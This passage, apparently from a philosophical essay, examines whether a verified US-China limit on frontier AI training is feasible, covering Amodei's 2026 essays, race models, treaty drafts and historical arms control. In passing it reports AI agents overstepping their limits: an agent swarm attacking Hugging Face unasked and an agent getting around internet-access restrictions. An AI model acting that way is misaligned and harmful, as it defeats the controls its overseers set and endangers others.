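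These reasons support different conclusions. The simplicity of the recipe concerns what people are able to do, although training a frontier model also takes an enormous number of chips. Governments could fix the lack of enforcement using the inspection methods that Scher and Thiergart describe. The claim about authoritarian countries is a forecast of what their leaders will choose, and it doesn't show that the democracies can't slow down. Amodei imagines the democracies doing so "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree" and objects that it would be futile.

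He did see a path to "a slight moderation". Democracies would deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years, and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He added that American policymakers had largely rejected even these proposals.

A month later, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month. This moved Anthropic closer to OpenAI's position. Rodriguez says OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

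One argument for the change is that a company that stops while a careless rival continues may lose its influence and achieve little. But the policy also makes each company's caution depend on what the others do. If two equally matched companies both adopt it, neither has the lead that would require it to pause, so both may continue even if both think their safeguards are inadequate.

By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was arguing that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Two things had convinced him. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which people call recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. His plan had three steps:

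1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

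He said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, so he didn't reverse his January view about stopping. It is less clear whether he reversed his view about "substantially slowing". In January he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and in September he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If these describe roughly the same threshold, the delay could double the wait, which sounds substantial.

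Amodei explained the change by saying that the danger had grown. That is a reason to think a slowdown more desirable, but it could make one more feasible only indirectly, because frightened governments and companies may agree to things they would otherwise refuse. He also says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. That is an objection to the usefulness of a pause, not its feasibility.

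In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause, and don't affect whether anyone could carry one out. The first counts against a pause that leaves out authoritarian states, but it would count against one that includes them only if they were likely to cheat.

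The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, separates the reasons similarly and asks Amodei which one he is relying on. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would welcome a pause that bound every relevant party, or whether his other objections are enough for him to oppose even that. Mowshowitz presumes he would oppose it. The answer matters because a treaty with good inspections would meet the objection about rivals but not the other two.

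Amodei also promised that if Anthropic stopped believing that people could build AI safely, "we would stop". So he evidently thinks that Anthropic can stop, and his claim that stopping is infeasible must be about the world as a whole. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which also shows that it can hold back when it chooses.

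The promise and the February policy cover different situations, though they seem to conflict. The policy applies when safeguards are inadequate for now, while the promise applies if Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely at all. The promise contains no exception for rivals' behaviour.

The value of Amodei's promise depends on what would change his mind. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". By September he had found enough evidence to ask for a slower pace, so the requirement can be met. But he hasn't said what evidence would lead him to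 stop, so outsiders can't tell whether he is keeping the promise.

### Washington's refusal and Beijing's

Trump rejected the September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Homeland Security News Wire attributes the rejection to a fear of losing ground to China. Trump doesn't claim that his government couldn't slow American companies down. According to Alberto, Sam Altman of OpenAI responded indirectly that Trump could win a Nobel Peace Prize. Offering someone an incentive only makes sense if you think he can do what you want.

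According to Alberto, Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party-owned newspaper, which described the call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, protect American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

The reaction is easier to understand given the terms. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese official could reject an arrangement designed to keep China behind and still accept the verified US-China limit, which would bind both countries equally. So the reaction is weak evidence about whether China would accept that limit. It is better evidence that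 China won't accept a slowdown combined with the present chip controls, and someone who wants the limit may have to decide whether it matters more than those controls.

The American and Chinese governments can each tell their own citizens that they won't slow down because the other won't. If Trump said this to Xi, Xi could ask whether America would slow down if China did. Until one of them asks that question and gets an answer, nobody knows whether they disagree about a joint limit or only about going first.

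### Whether calling a halt infeasible makes it so

Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, and a co-author who signs as Gabe accuse people who worry about AI of creating the obstacle they complain about. They told these people, "YOU ARE the Overton window." The Overton window is the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss. Leahy and Gabe had met many people who privately thought it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped. These people considered a halt infeasible and were afraid of falling outside the window, so they hid their view and argued in public for milder policies.

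The charge is plausible when people's support depends on how much support they expect from others. Suppose an AI treaty needs 67 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and 70 senators would vote for it, but only if they expected it to pass. If well-known experts tell them that it has no chance, all 70 vote against it and the experts turn out to be right. If the experts had said that it would pass, it would have passed. But if no more than 40 senators would vote for the treaty even if they expected it to pass, it fails whatever the experts say. The charge therefore depends on whether there is hidden support. It doesn't apply to technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of finding secret data centres, because optimism doesn't reduce them.

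The events of September offer some evidence of hidden support in the industry for a slower pace. Soon after Amodei called for one, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express. Rival leaders may therefore have been closer to agreement than their public statements suggested, though endorsing the idea required little of them. Trump's answer shows that agreement among executives isn't enough.

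When it suits his case, Amodei accepts that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In January he called the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", presumably because people who think they are doomed stop trying to save themselves. People who think a slowdown is untenable may also stop trying to achieve one, and they are more likely to think so if the head of a leading AI company tells them.

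Leahy and Gabe also say that hiding one's real view to gain influence is lying. A reader of their essay replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another reader suggested that many people don't call for a halt because they don't want one. Amodei's published position fits that explanation, since he says a pause would be undesirable. Even if he is sincere, he can make a pause less likely by calling it infeasible.

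People who want a halt can acknowledge that governments won't agree to one at present and still say that they would support it if governments did. They can also say what would have to change first. A senator who hears this learns that a halt has one more supporter, as well as that its odds are poor.

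## How likely success is if the agent tries

The scalar test measures how likely an agent would be to succeed if it tried. To apply it to the US-China limit on AI training, we need at least a rough estimate of that likelihood for each agent.

### Multiplying two chances

No single company or government can create the limit alone. An agent i that tries to create it will succeed only if enough others join, and if the limit then works:

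P(success | i tries) = P(others join | i tries) × P(success | all try)

"Success" needs a definition and a date. Let it mean a verified limit that is in force within three years and lasts for its agreed term. These invented figures show the arithmetic:

| Agent | Others join if it tries | Limit works if all try | Success if it tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| The US government | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

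With these figures, the same limit is four times as feasible for the government as for the company. The whole difference comes from the first factor, because a government is more likely than a company to get Beijing and the other developers to adopt the limit too.

Real estimates would be ranges. If the government's first factor were between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, its chance of success would be between 0.08 and 0.48. That range is too wide to settle much, but separating the factors helps people see where they disagree. Someone who calls the limit infeasible should be able to say which factor they think is close to zero.

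The estimate also depends on what counts as trying. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) imagines four furniture removers who drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. One of them, Kewa, expects the other three to run away. Lawford-Smith argues that he has no duty to lift his share if he believes the others won't lift theirs, but that he may well have a duty to persuade them. For Kewa, trying includes shouting at the others to come back. Similarly, a government that says it would join a treaty but waits for somebody else to propose one has hardly tried. The 0.4 should be the chance of success for a government that sends negotiators, makes offers and persists.

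Each party is tempted to wait because it learns something from seeing who else commits. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* models groups whose members can act at different times. Members have a reason to delay until others have committed, but time can also help them coordinate. A treaty can reduce the temptation to wait by taking effect only when both countries have ratified it, so neither has to go first.

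### Why the chance of trying doesn't belong in the estimate

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the US government will try. The chance that it tries and succeeds is then 0.05 × 0.24, or 1.2 per cent. A forecaster who wants to know whether the US government will bring about a limit should use that number.

When deciding whether to try, the government should use the probability that it would succeed if it tried, which is 24 per cent. It shouldn't use the overall probability of success, because that falls as the government becomes more reluctant to try, so its own reluctance would give it a better excuse not to.

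A campaigner who raised the chance of Washington trying from 5 to 15 per cent would raise the chance of a limit from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent. So a campaigner, a forecaster and a president can accept the same facts and correctly give different answers.

### What would get the others to join

Zofia Stemplowska proposes asking what incentives would bring agents to act. For the first factor, this means asking what China would want in return for joining, rather than whether it would join.

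Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance that Beijing and the others would join is 0.2 if America keeps all its restrictions on chip exports, and 0.5 if it lifts some of them. Lifting some would then raise the government's chance of success from 0.12 to 0.30. An official who knew this and still called the limit infeasible would mean that he didn't want to lift the restrictions. Perhaps he would be right, since more chips might help China cheat, but that is a reason to think the limit isn't worth the concession, rather than that it's infeasible. The incentive also has to be one that somebody is able to offer. Even if Beijing would sign in exchange for Taiwan's chip factories, that wouldn't show the limit is feasible if nobody could hand them over.

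Some incentives come from voters. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect rapid job losses to do more to bring about a ban on advanced AI than accidents would. A company can dismiss an accident as a fault it has fixed, but unemployed workers are harder to ignore. Unions also have experience organising across borders. They conclude that people who want a ban may have to allow, or even hasten, automation so that workers feel the threat.

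They admit that this is ethically dubious. It could also backfire, because mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power, which would be less likely to cooperate with each other. The same shock could therefore make Washington more likely to try and Beijing less likely to join. They call the gentler plan of slowing automation "unlikely to be feasible", since a coalition is hard to build before workers see a clear threat. That is itself a necessity claim, and before accepting it we would want to know how hard anyone had tried to build such a coalition.

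### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the chance of others joining is close to zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a mathematical model. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

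In the model, two states each choose once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. One of them eventually wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1
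- −C for a catastrophe, where C can be as large as we like

Write s for the chance that a state avoids catastrophe if it wins, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced. The expected payoff to state i against its rival j is then:

EU = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states, on which of them race, and on a parameter σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it works more like the amount of luck in the contest, because some state always wins in their formulas. If two states are equal and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time.

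Take W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and C = 3, so that a catastrophe is three times as far below losing the race as winning is above it. The formula gives these payoffs to the first state:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does better to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Both states prefer the outcome in which they both pause, but each may end up racing because it doesn't trust the other.

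For equal states with the same W and σ, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the position the table shows. If C is above 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races.

The second threshold is so high because pausing alone does little to reduce the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both states race and still about 12 per cent if only one does, since the racing state will probably win. The pausing state gives up most of its chance of victory to reduce the danger by less than three percentage points. People who say that America shouldn't slow down alone are relying on something like this calculation. But it is not an argument against a joint pause, which in the model removes the danger completely.

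Racing also wins more often when the prize is large and luck matters little. The thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W falls to 0.7, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if σ instead rises to 0.2.

The result changes again if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader prefers to pause even against a racing rival once C is above about 1. The follower will race against a pausing leader until C is above about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which is what American opponents of a slowdown fear.

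Some of the model's assumptions make a pause look more likely than it is. The model assumes that a pause would remove all the risk, which a real one wouldn't, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make pausing rational in fewer cases. They also treat each country as a single rational actor, although an American president has to think about the next election. Other assumptions make a pause look less likely, because the model leaves out inspectors and penalties for cheating, either of which would make racing less attractive.

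The model also describes states that choose without an agreement. At C = 3, a state that must choose first should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause too. At C = 6, a 13 per cent chance is enough. Washington wouldn't need that much confidence to propose a treaty, because a proposal doesn't oblige it to stop before China does.

The model can't show what value Trump and Xi assign to C. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders see the danger as growing, and cite the open letters and Bletchley summit of 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so concern about AI can fall as well as rise when governments change.

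### Whether racing pays

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, without a full mathematical model, against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. People who favour a race think that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, so they see a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is better for a country whatever its rival does.

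Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correct this picture twice. They lower the value of a race in which both sides take part, since a race makes several independent catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war. It also leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, and tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use to a developer that can't afford to stop. Then they lower the value of racing alone, because a small lead may not bring domination and a rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The payoffs to one country change as follows:

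| | Neither races | Only it races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After both corrections | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They ask readers to take only the order of these numbers seriously. Even the corrected order gives a country some reason to race. Racing is better than not racing if the rival races and just as good if the rival holds back, so a country that couldn't influence its rival would lose nothing by racing.

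So their case depends on how much one country's choice influences its rival's. They argue that a country that races persuades its rival to race as well, while one that holds back can use diplomacy and other means to keep its rival from starting. To see how much influence is enough, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that China would hold back if America raced. On the corrected payoffs, racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to America. Not racing is worth three times the chance that China holds back in response, so it is the better choice only if that chance is at least 47 per cent. If human extinction is much worse than defeat, as they suggest it may be, less influence would be enough.

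The best reply is that China will race anyway. America would then face most of the danger whatever it did, and holding back would only add the danger of Chinese domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that nobody can be certain a rival will race no matter what, and that in 2025 the two countries weren't yet in a race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved between countries. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain, and they don't estimate how likely cooperation is.

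Supporters of racing have given reasons to expect China to compete. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that any great power will need independent, cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* warns Americans not to imagine that they have "a responsible co-pilot", and says the dangers can be averted only if America leads. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, however, cites evidence that Americans have misunderstood China's priorities in AI, and that talk of a race is damaging cooperation.

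The first of these reasons doesn't rule out an equal limit, because if both countries stop at the same level, both still have independent AI at the frontier. The second is a reason to insist on inspections, which the verified limit already includes. But if Chinese leaders want to overtake America rather than just keep up, they may refuse a limit that freezes them a few months behind.

### A treaty that somebody has already written

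Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the kind of treaty that the two governments could sign. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett is one of them. Their agreement sets limits by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
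- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

By the proposal's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the agreement's upper limit would allow. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some research on algorithms, which Barnett thinks any lasting limit would need. Verifying the ban would mean tracking perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

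A draft like this is mainly relevant to the second factor, the chance that a limit works if everyone tries. Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They are less confident about how long it would last, because a covert project or a country outside the agreement could break it.

They also estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. A limit meant to run for several years would therefore need other countries to join before it expired. They expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if necessary.

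We learn less from the draft about the first factor. Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. But they believe political will would follow if leaders understood the danger, and they say even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt.

That assumption is doubtful, because people who believe the danger is real don't all want to stop. Fear may lead some to support a treaty and others to try to build the AI first. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, yet Amodei calls a pause undesirable. They also report that Elon Musk joined the race because he thought it would happen without him.

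Their answer is to build the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments might also find a slower pace easier to accept than a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a report in July called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. A slowdown would be harder to inspect than a halt, because inspectors would have to check how fast each country was going instead of only looking for banned training.

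### Why one success in history doesn't prove much

Supporters of ambitious proposals often point out that people once thought abolishing the slave trade was impossible. William Hague, then British foreign secretary, said so at a G8 meeting in 2013 when he called for an end to sexual violence in war. The philosopher Thomas Pogge makes a similar argument, citing the 11,000 people of Manchester who signed a petition against slavery in 1787.

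Southwood and Wiens, in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”*, call this the Appeal to History, and say that it depends on the following premise: if something happened, it was feasible beforehand. Räikkä thought the premise trivially true. They think it is false, and their argument has two steps:

1. An outcome is feasible in given circumstances only if it wouldn't be a fluke for it to come about in them.
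2. Some things that actually happened were flukes, given the circumstances beforehand.

So some things happened without having been feasible. They cite Estlund's example of drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first try. Someone who does this shows that it is possible, but not that they are able to do it.

Southwood and Wiens think we can still learn from history, and they don't claim that the abolition of slavery was a fluke. But to learn from it, we have to ask how people succeeded and whether they would still have succeeded if events had gone a little differently. Many countries abolished slavery at different times and by different means, so luck is a poor explanation. We would know much less if only one country had done so. Similarly, one collapsed negotiation doesn't prove that a treaty was infeasible, since bad luck may have ruined it.

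### Three technologies that people restrained

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied, and in 1975 those who met at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. This shows that researchers can stop without a treaty when their peers ask them to. But few laboratories could do the work, the pause lasted only months, and no company had promised investors hundreds of billions of dollars.

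The ban on biological weapons worked less well. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons altogether. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous programme for nearly two decades. The treaty had no inspectors, so the case shows the danger of unverified agreements. It is also weaker evidence about AI because American officials thought biological weapons had little military use, and few people think that about advanced AI.

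Attempts to control nuclear weapons have both failed and succeeded. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused to join. In 1987 the same two countries agreed in the INF Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 of them by 1991, and inspectors from each side monitored a missile plant in the other's country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

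The INF Treaty is the closest of these to the US-China limit, because two rivals agreed to it and checked each other's compliance. It also shows that the first factor can change, since the Soviet Union refused inspection in 1946 and accepted it in 1987. But both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither depended on the treaty for its survival. The missiles also had no civilian use, whereas the chips that train an AI to design weapons can also run a hospital's software. And to cheat, a government would have to build more missiles but could just copy a finished AI model.

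These cases make it hard to believe that rivals can never verify a limit on a dangerous technology. But we can't use them to estimate how likely success is for AI, because there are too few of them, we chose them because they are famous, and the Soviet leaders who signed in 1987 had different incentives from Xi.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

How agents act when they have something to lose from restraint is better evidence than what they say. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving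 a release planned for October.

These pauses say little about the first factor, because OpenAI was responding to its own safety problems and wasn't asking anyone to join it.

Amodei's September essay did ask others to join. When Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the two companies' new commitments within days. So one company's move can bring in a rival, at least when the move requires little sacrifice. However, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. His response illustrates the problem with the company's 0.1 chance of success, since the company may persuade several competitors but not all of them.

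On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The government brought rivals together in a way that no company could. But NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It also doesn't limit training, so it is better evidence that companies will accept a common auditor than that they will accept a common cap on training.

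The two governments have their dialogue, which includes an incident channel, and their unwritten agreement on military decisions. Some arms control began with talks like these, but many other talks produced no agreement. Neither government has yet formally offered the other a limit on training, so the most direct test of the first factor hasn't taken place.

### Polls and forecasts

Most Americans say they want more caution. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. About 60 per cent supported the six-month pause the institute had called for in 2023. In a YouGov poll that year, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The AP-NORC poll also found concern, so the worry isn't just a product of a campaign group's questions.

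Support may shrink when people hear about the drawbacks. It is easier to say yes to "Should companies wait until it is safe?" than to "Should America sign a treaty with China that lets Chinese inspectors into its data centres and may slow economic growth?" Polls of Americans are also mostly evidence about whether Washington will try, because American opinion affects Xi only if it changes what America offers.

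Forecasts often combine the chance that governments try with the chance that they succeed if they try. A forecast that gives a treaty a 2 per cent chance by 2030 could come from a 4 per cent chance of trying and a 50 per cent chance of success, or from a 50 per cent chance of trying and a 4 per cent chance of success. The treaty would be fairly feasible in the first case and nearly hopeless in the second. It would be more useful to ask, "If the United States formally proposes a verified limit by the end of 2027, will China sign one within two years?"

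Forecasts of AI progress also matter because they affect the deadline. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate might be ready by 2033 but would be too late for 2028.

### Where the evidence conflicts

The game theory seems to conflict with how leaders behave. On the model's central assumptions, two equal states have reason to pause together once they think that, relative to losing, a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Many people would consider extinction far worse than that, yet the two governments aren't negotiating a pause. Their leaders may think catastrophe is unlikely, fear it but expect the other side to cheat, or care more about the next few years than the model assumes.

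Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Better evidence of danger might persuade a leader who thinks the risk is small. It wouldn't reassure one who expects the other side to cheat, but inspections might. Neither would do much to persuade a president who thinks a slowdown would make his party lose an election, though public anger about jobs might.

Public opinion also conflicts with American policy. Polls suggest that a president could find support for a limit, but that support hasn't been enough to make Trump try, and he has rejected a slower pace. His refusal makes a limit less likely to happen, but it doesn't lower the chance that a president who tried would succeed, and another president might decide differently.

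The disagreement about China matters most for the estimate. The history of inspections and the technical work on verification give some support to a middling figure for the second factor, provided that the governments start soon and other countries eventually join. There is much less evidence for the first factor. Neither China's hostile reaction to Amodei's terms nor its willingness to hold talks is strong evidence of how it would respond to an equal limit. Everything above is consistent with a 10 per cent chance that Beijing would join one, and also with a 50 per cent chance. Washington could learn more by making an offer that specifies the inspections and the treatment of chip exports than anyone could by arguing about the figure.

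## What infeasibility removes and what it leaves

Premise four of the argument for risky AI is that infeasible options drop out of the comparison. But when someone shows that an option is out of reach, or unlikely to succeed, any of four things may follow:

1. We exclude it and compare only the options that are left.
2. We keep it, but discount it by its chance of success.
3. We make it a goal and do things now that would make it feasible later.
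4. We give up on it, but somebody still deserves blame, or owes an apology or compensation, because it is out of reach.

More than one of these can apply to the same option. Southwood imagines someone who has to return a friend's first edition of Newton's *Principia* but deliberately burns it. Deliberating about whether to return the book is now pointless because he can't, but he has still wronged his friend and owes him a great deal of money.

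### Which effect goes with which obstacle

| Obstacle | Does the option stay in the comparison? | What else may follow |
|---|---|---|
| A hard constraint | No | Blame or compensation, if somebody created the obstacle |
| A soft constraint | Yes, discounted | A duty to weaken the obstacle |
| No group that can decide | Not for the group, but its members can still consider their own steps | A duty on members to organise |
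| Other people's unwillingness | Yes, discounted | A duty to persuade them, and blame for them if they could have agreed |
| The agent's own unwillingness | Yes, at full value | Blame for the agent if it refuses |

*Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert 2017) defends the first two rows. A supposed duty is void if it conflicts with a hard constraint, but a conflict with a soft constraint may only weaken it. For example, a union deciding whether to demand a 10 or 20 per cent raise has to compare each demand's chance of success as well as its size. Very poor workers should probably seek the likelier 10 per cent, while workers who could manage without a raise may reasonably hold out for 20.

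Southwood argues that a question isn't fit for people to deliberate about together if they have no way to decide it together. Humanity has no way to decide together whether to limit AI, so it can't sensibly deliberate about that. But individuals can still deliberate about their own actions, such as a minister considering whether to call a conference or a voter considering whether to write to her senator.

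Other people's unwillingness is a fact we have to plan around. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) describes campaigners against the death penalty who know that appeals to human dignity will win few votes, while complaints about the cost of executions will win more. Ignoring this would be irresponsible. But the voters could have cared about dignity, so the campaigners can plan around their indifference and still blame them for it.

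*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* (2024) sorts constraints by how they look to the agent who faces them. It calls natural impossibilities "Barriers", limited resources "Limitations", limits on the agent's abilities "Boundaries", and other people's unwillingness a "Rubber Wall". The agent's own unwillingness is not one of the four, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

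Agents who expect to weaken later are an exception. Gilabert imagines Celeste, the gifted leader of a political party, who could do more for social justice than her successor Delia. But after many years in power, she has good reason to fear that she will become corrupt. She can't treat her own corruption as something outside her control, because she could resist it. But it would be reckless to ignore the danger. Gilabert sees reasons both for her to stay and for her to step down. If she steps down, he thinks, she should regret it, try to strengthen her character, and work to change the rules that make corruption tempting.

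A president who doubts that the US government would keep to an AI limit for as long as it is meant to last may count that doubt against the limit if he also tries to make compliance more likely, for instance by asking Congress to write the limit into law. His own reluctance to sign today doesn't count against the limit, because he can end that reluctance by signing.

### The case for excluding more

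So far only hard constraints and missing groups remove anything from the comparison. The best case for removing more comes from Southwood's account, on which an option is feasible if it is worth deliberating about. He thinks the point of deliberation is to determine what we do by deciding what to do. Deliberation can't achieve this if something insurmountable prevents us from doing the thing, deciding to do it, or succeeding because we decided to. The last condition rules out flukes, such as hitting a bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded.

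On this account, political disagreement can also make an option infeasible. If two parties' disagreement is intractable, they can't reach a joint decision, so they have nothing to deliberate about together. Southwood mentions an agreement between the United States and China about the South China Sea as a possible example of an infeasible option. A defender of risky AI could say the same of a limit on AI training, which would also require those two governments to agree.

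Excluding options also has practical advantages. A government has few skilled negotiators, and if they spend two years on a hopeless treaty, they can't use that time to negotiate a modest one. People who disagree about values can also often agree about what is possible. A progressive and a conservative who will never agree on whether an immigration policy is good may agree that the government could adopt it, and so agree on what to debate.

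Gilabert warns against ruling out every option whose probability of success falls below a fixed threshold, because doing so ignores differences that matter. Suppose a psychopath will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on his first try. The chance is 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. It would be odd to say he has a duty to draw the jack, but he obviously has a duty to draw a card.

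Southwood can accept this. The father can't decide to draw the jack, but he can decide to draw a card and hope for the jack. Similarly, Washington can't decide by itself that there will be a US-China limit, but it can decide to offer one. Even if we exclude the limit from Washington's options, the offer remains, and we have to ask whether its chance of success justifies its drawbacks. The case for wider exclusion therefore helps the defender of risky AI less than it first seems to.

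The defender would also have to show that the disagreement is intractable, which is hard when neither government has formally offered the other a limit. Southwood himself warns that people often call a proposal infeasible because a more demanding version of it is. Someone may call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because they can't see how to get one without higher petrol prices. Likewise, an official who calls an AI limit infeasible may mean a limit that leaves every American export control in place.

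These mistakes tend to last, because people stop examining an option once they have excluded it. If a government excludes the limit to save its negotiators' time, it should set a date to reconsider it.

### How small a chance is worth taking

If an option stays in the comparison, we need a way to discount it. Lawford-Smith describes the choice as weighing the probabilities of outcomes against how desirable the outcomes are and how risky the actions are. Feasibility helps us estimate the probabilities, but it doesn't determine what we should choose.

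Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is:

- 10 per cent if everyone builds AI at the present pace
- 5 per cent if the US-China limit comes into force, including other dangers during the delay, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped
- 10.5 per cent if a costly attempt at a limit fails, perhaps because a less careful developer gained ground in the meantime

These figures are invented. If p is the attempt's chance of success, the attempt is safer than building when:

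5p + 10.5(1 − p) < 10

This is true when p is greater than 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9 per cent. More generally, p must exceed the extra risk from failure divided by the sum of that extra risk and the risk that success would remove.

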